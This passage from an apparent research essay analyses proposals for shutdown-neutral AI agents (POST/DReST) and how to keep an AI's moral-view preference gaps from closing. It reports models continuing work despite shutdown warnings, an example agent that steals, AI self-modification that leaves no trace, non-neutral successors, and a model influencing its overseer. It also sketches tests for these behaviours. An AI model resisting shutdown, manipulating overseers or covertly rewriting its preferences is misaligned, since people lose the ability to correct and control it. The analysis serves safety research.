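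He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In tests by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models kept working through a shutdown warning between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less for two of them and to 72% for the third, Grok 4. The models were working on mathematics problems, with nothing harmful at stake.

Thorstad also objects to the lost performance, which he calls a safety tax. Even if pressing the delay button gives access to a hundred times as many coins, a DReST agent presses it only half the time. He compares the agent to a person who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay tax, whether or not they are jailed, and ignores how not paying affects their chance of being jailed.

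Thornley answers the charge of bad reasoning. The tax-dodger goes wrong because they prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, but a POST agent has no corresponding preference between a long run and a short one. And if he is right about deployment, the agent will not randomize how long it runs there.

Neutrality can still leave the user much worse off, as one of Thornley's own examples shows. An agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%. If the agent keeps running, it earns another $100. Stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so a neutral agent steals. The user can expect about $100 from honest work and about $3 from theft. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. That reply is reasonable if the first theft does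 little damage.

### Two moral views are not two shutdown times

Unlike running time, moral views do not sort outcomes into separate classes, because both views score every outcome. This difference affects each stage of the proposal. The work on POST does not discuss moral views, so the comparison is an inference.

Training is the easiest stage to adapt. A designer could label A = (10, 0) a human-view option and B = (0, 10) an animal-view option, then reward the AI less for repeating a label. The AI would learn to choose at random between them while still taking A+ over A. But if an option at (12, 12) were added with its own label, the AI would learn to choose it only a third of the time, although both views rank it first. To avoid this, the designer must know both views' scores and remove every option beaten by another before assigning labels. A trainer of POST agents can identify the classes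 with a clock, without a theory of how much a bird's suffering matters.

ILPACS transfers badly to an AI that cannot compare moral views. In the rigged draw between A and B, it forbids a sacrifice that a unanimity rule over expected scores allows. If the AI gives up one unit to make A 99% likely, the expected scores move from (5, 5) to (8.91, 0.09), which is a gain on the human view.

With a third option, ILPACS can forbid something that both views favour. Let C be a compromise at (9, 9). An AI with no exchange rate has a gap between C and A, because A is better on the human view, and likewise between C and B. It can pay one point on each positive score to make C more likely:

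| Lottery | Human-view programme | Animal-view programme | Compromise | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | (10, 0), 45% | (0, 10), 45% | (9, 9), 10% | (5.4, 5.4) |
| Paid | (9, 0), 5% | (0, 9), 5% | (8, 8), 90% | (7.65, 7.65) |

All three results are worse in the paid lottery, so ILPACS requires the AI to refuse it. Yet paying raises the expected score on both views by 2.25. The conflict can remain even when the weights range only from 0.4 to 0.6, as it does with a compromise at (5.9, 5.9) and a cost of 0.1. Shutdown times avoid the problem because a POST agent does not treat any running time as a compromise between two others.

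The coffee robot chooses at random between identical cups because its user doesn't care which one arrives. But when an AI chooses at random between A and B, the answer matters greatly on each view, so on one view, it would be worth giving something up to shift the odds. The first step of the shutdown argument has a similar weakness here. An AI that ranks gambles by their expected scores on two views, with no exchange rate between them, violates Negative Dominance.

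Deployment doesn't solve the problem either. Uncertainty turns a POST agent's options into same-length lotteries, which it can rank. But when the outcomes of A and B are uncertain, each option still has two expected scores, one for each moral view. The designer could fix an exchange rate between the views, as they do between running times, but that would fill the gap they wanted to keep.

### Tools for keeping a moral gap open

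Training the AI to keep its plans seems to have the fewest drawbacks of the tools a designer might try. In the weak form described above, plan-keeping removes the losses that made completion attractive. Copies of the AI working on the same budget would have to share a record of the options they had turned down. Otherwise one copy might swap A for B and another might swap B for A−. Plan-keeping does not give the AI a reason to refuse completion, though, so its gaps could still gradually close.

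The designer could give the AI a reason to keep its gaps by making it value its present pattern of preferences for its own sake. The effect depends on how this value enters the scores. One way is to add a third view that scores 1 if the gaps stay open and 0 if they close. In the three budget rounds, planning then gives (450, 450, 1), and completing with a weight of 0.3 gives (400, 500, 0). The AI still has no preference between them. With the third view, the AI would not prefer completion even if a bribe made it score higher on both other views, but an AI that chooses at random when it has no preference may still complete its preferences.

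Subtracting a penalty from both original scores works better. With a penalty of 50 points on each view, completing leads to (350, 450), and the AI prefers to keep planning. If the third round offered $1,000 instead of $100, the penalty would have to be 500, so a fixed penalty fails once the stakes are large enough. Giving the pattern strict priority over everything else would work at any stakes, but the AI would then resist designers who wanted to correct its preferences and refuse to learn a correct exchange rate if one exists.

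Penalising self-modification during training is difficult because an AI may complete its preferences without leaving a visible trace, whereas a trainer can measure its running time with a clock. A penalty on editing its own code would not catch an AI that left its stored preferences unchanged but always settled gaps in favour of people, or one that passed every hard choice to a spreadsheet containing a weight of 0.6.

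A more modest aim is to require human approval, so that the AI may complete its preferences only if a named person agrees to the particular rate. This suits moral views better than a permanent gap does, since it leaves room for evidence and for legitimate decisions. Gaps also make the arrangement safer in one respect, because an AI with no preference between weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has no reason to steer the person towards either. The weakness is that the AI can keep asking. If a tired trustee says yes to one request in a hundred, the gaps will probably close within 70 requests, so the designer should also limit how often the AI may ask. The overseer test with Llama-3.2-3B is also a warning, because even after DReST training the model chose to influence the person in charge on 47% of prompts.

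The last problem is that an agent might create a successor that is not neutral. Thornley is not very worried about this in the case of shutdown, because an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral, and copying is easy. To build a capable successor that was not neutral, the agent would probably have to train it, and would itself have difficulty getting the successor to do what it wanted. People could also watch for such attempts.

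This reassurance is weaker for moral gaps, because a program that scores options at a fixed weight is easier to write than one that keeps two scores and remembers past offers. An AI that delegates the foundation's routine grants could create a successor with complete preferences just by writing the easier program. A designer could require any system the AI builds for allocating money to pass the same sweetening test as the AI, and have a person review the systems that fail.

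### Testing whether a gap lasts

Current models may have few gaps to preserve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made language models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models answered more decisively and consistently. They interpreted this as a sign of emerging completeness. Forced choices are weak evidence of this, since a model that always names the same one of two outcomes it cannot compare will appear to prefer it. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a little evidence from before DReST training, when Qwen almost always chose the longer run and Llama did so about four times in five. The two models are about the same size, so size does not explain the difference.

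A better test would run the sweetening check, offer the AI a chance to modify itself, and then run the check again. With B+ at (0, 11), four choices are enough to distinguish an AI that settles gaps at random from two of its possible completions:

| Choice | Gap still open | Completed at w = 0.5 | Completed at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Mixed | Mixed | A |
| A+ or B | Mixed | A+ | A+ |
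| A or B+ | Mixed | B+ | A |
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ | A+ |

Testers who looked only at the first choice would miss a completion at 0.5. They should shuffle and reword the options, so that they don't mistake a habit of picking the first one listed for a moral ranking.

Between the two checks, the tester offers to rewrite the AI's preferences. Some offers should require the AI to give up nothing, some should require a small sacrifice, and some should bring a gain on one view. The test should also include offers that bring a gain on both views as a control, since an AI that follows the unanimity rule ought to accept them. The tester must also carry out any rewrite the AI accepts, for instance by fine-tuning a language model on examples the model has chosen. Otherwise the test measures only the model's reports about itself. A comparison group that gets the same questions but no offer would show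 whether the questioning alone changes the answers.

Even if an AI refused every offer in a test, that would not establish that its gaps will last. By the same arithmetic as for drift, 300 refusals in a row make a 1% chance of accepting each offer unlikely, but they fit a 0.1% chance quite well, which would make completion almost certain over 10,000 opportunities.
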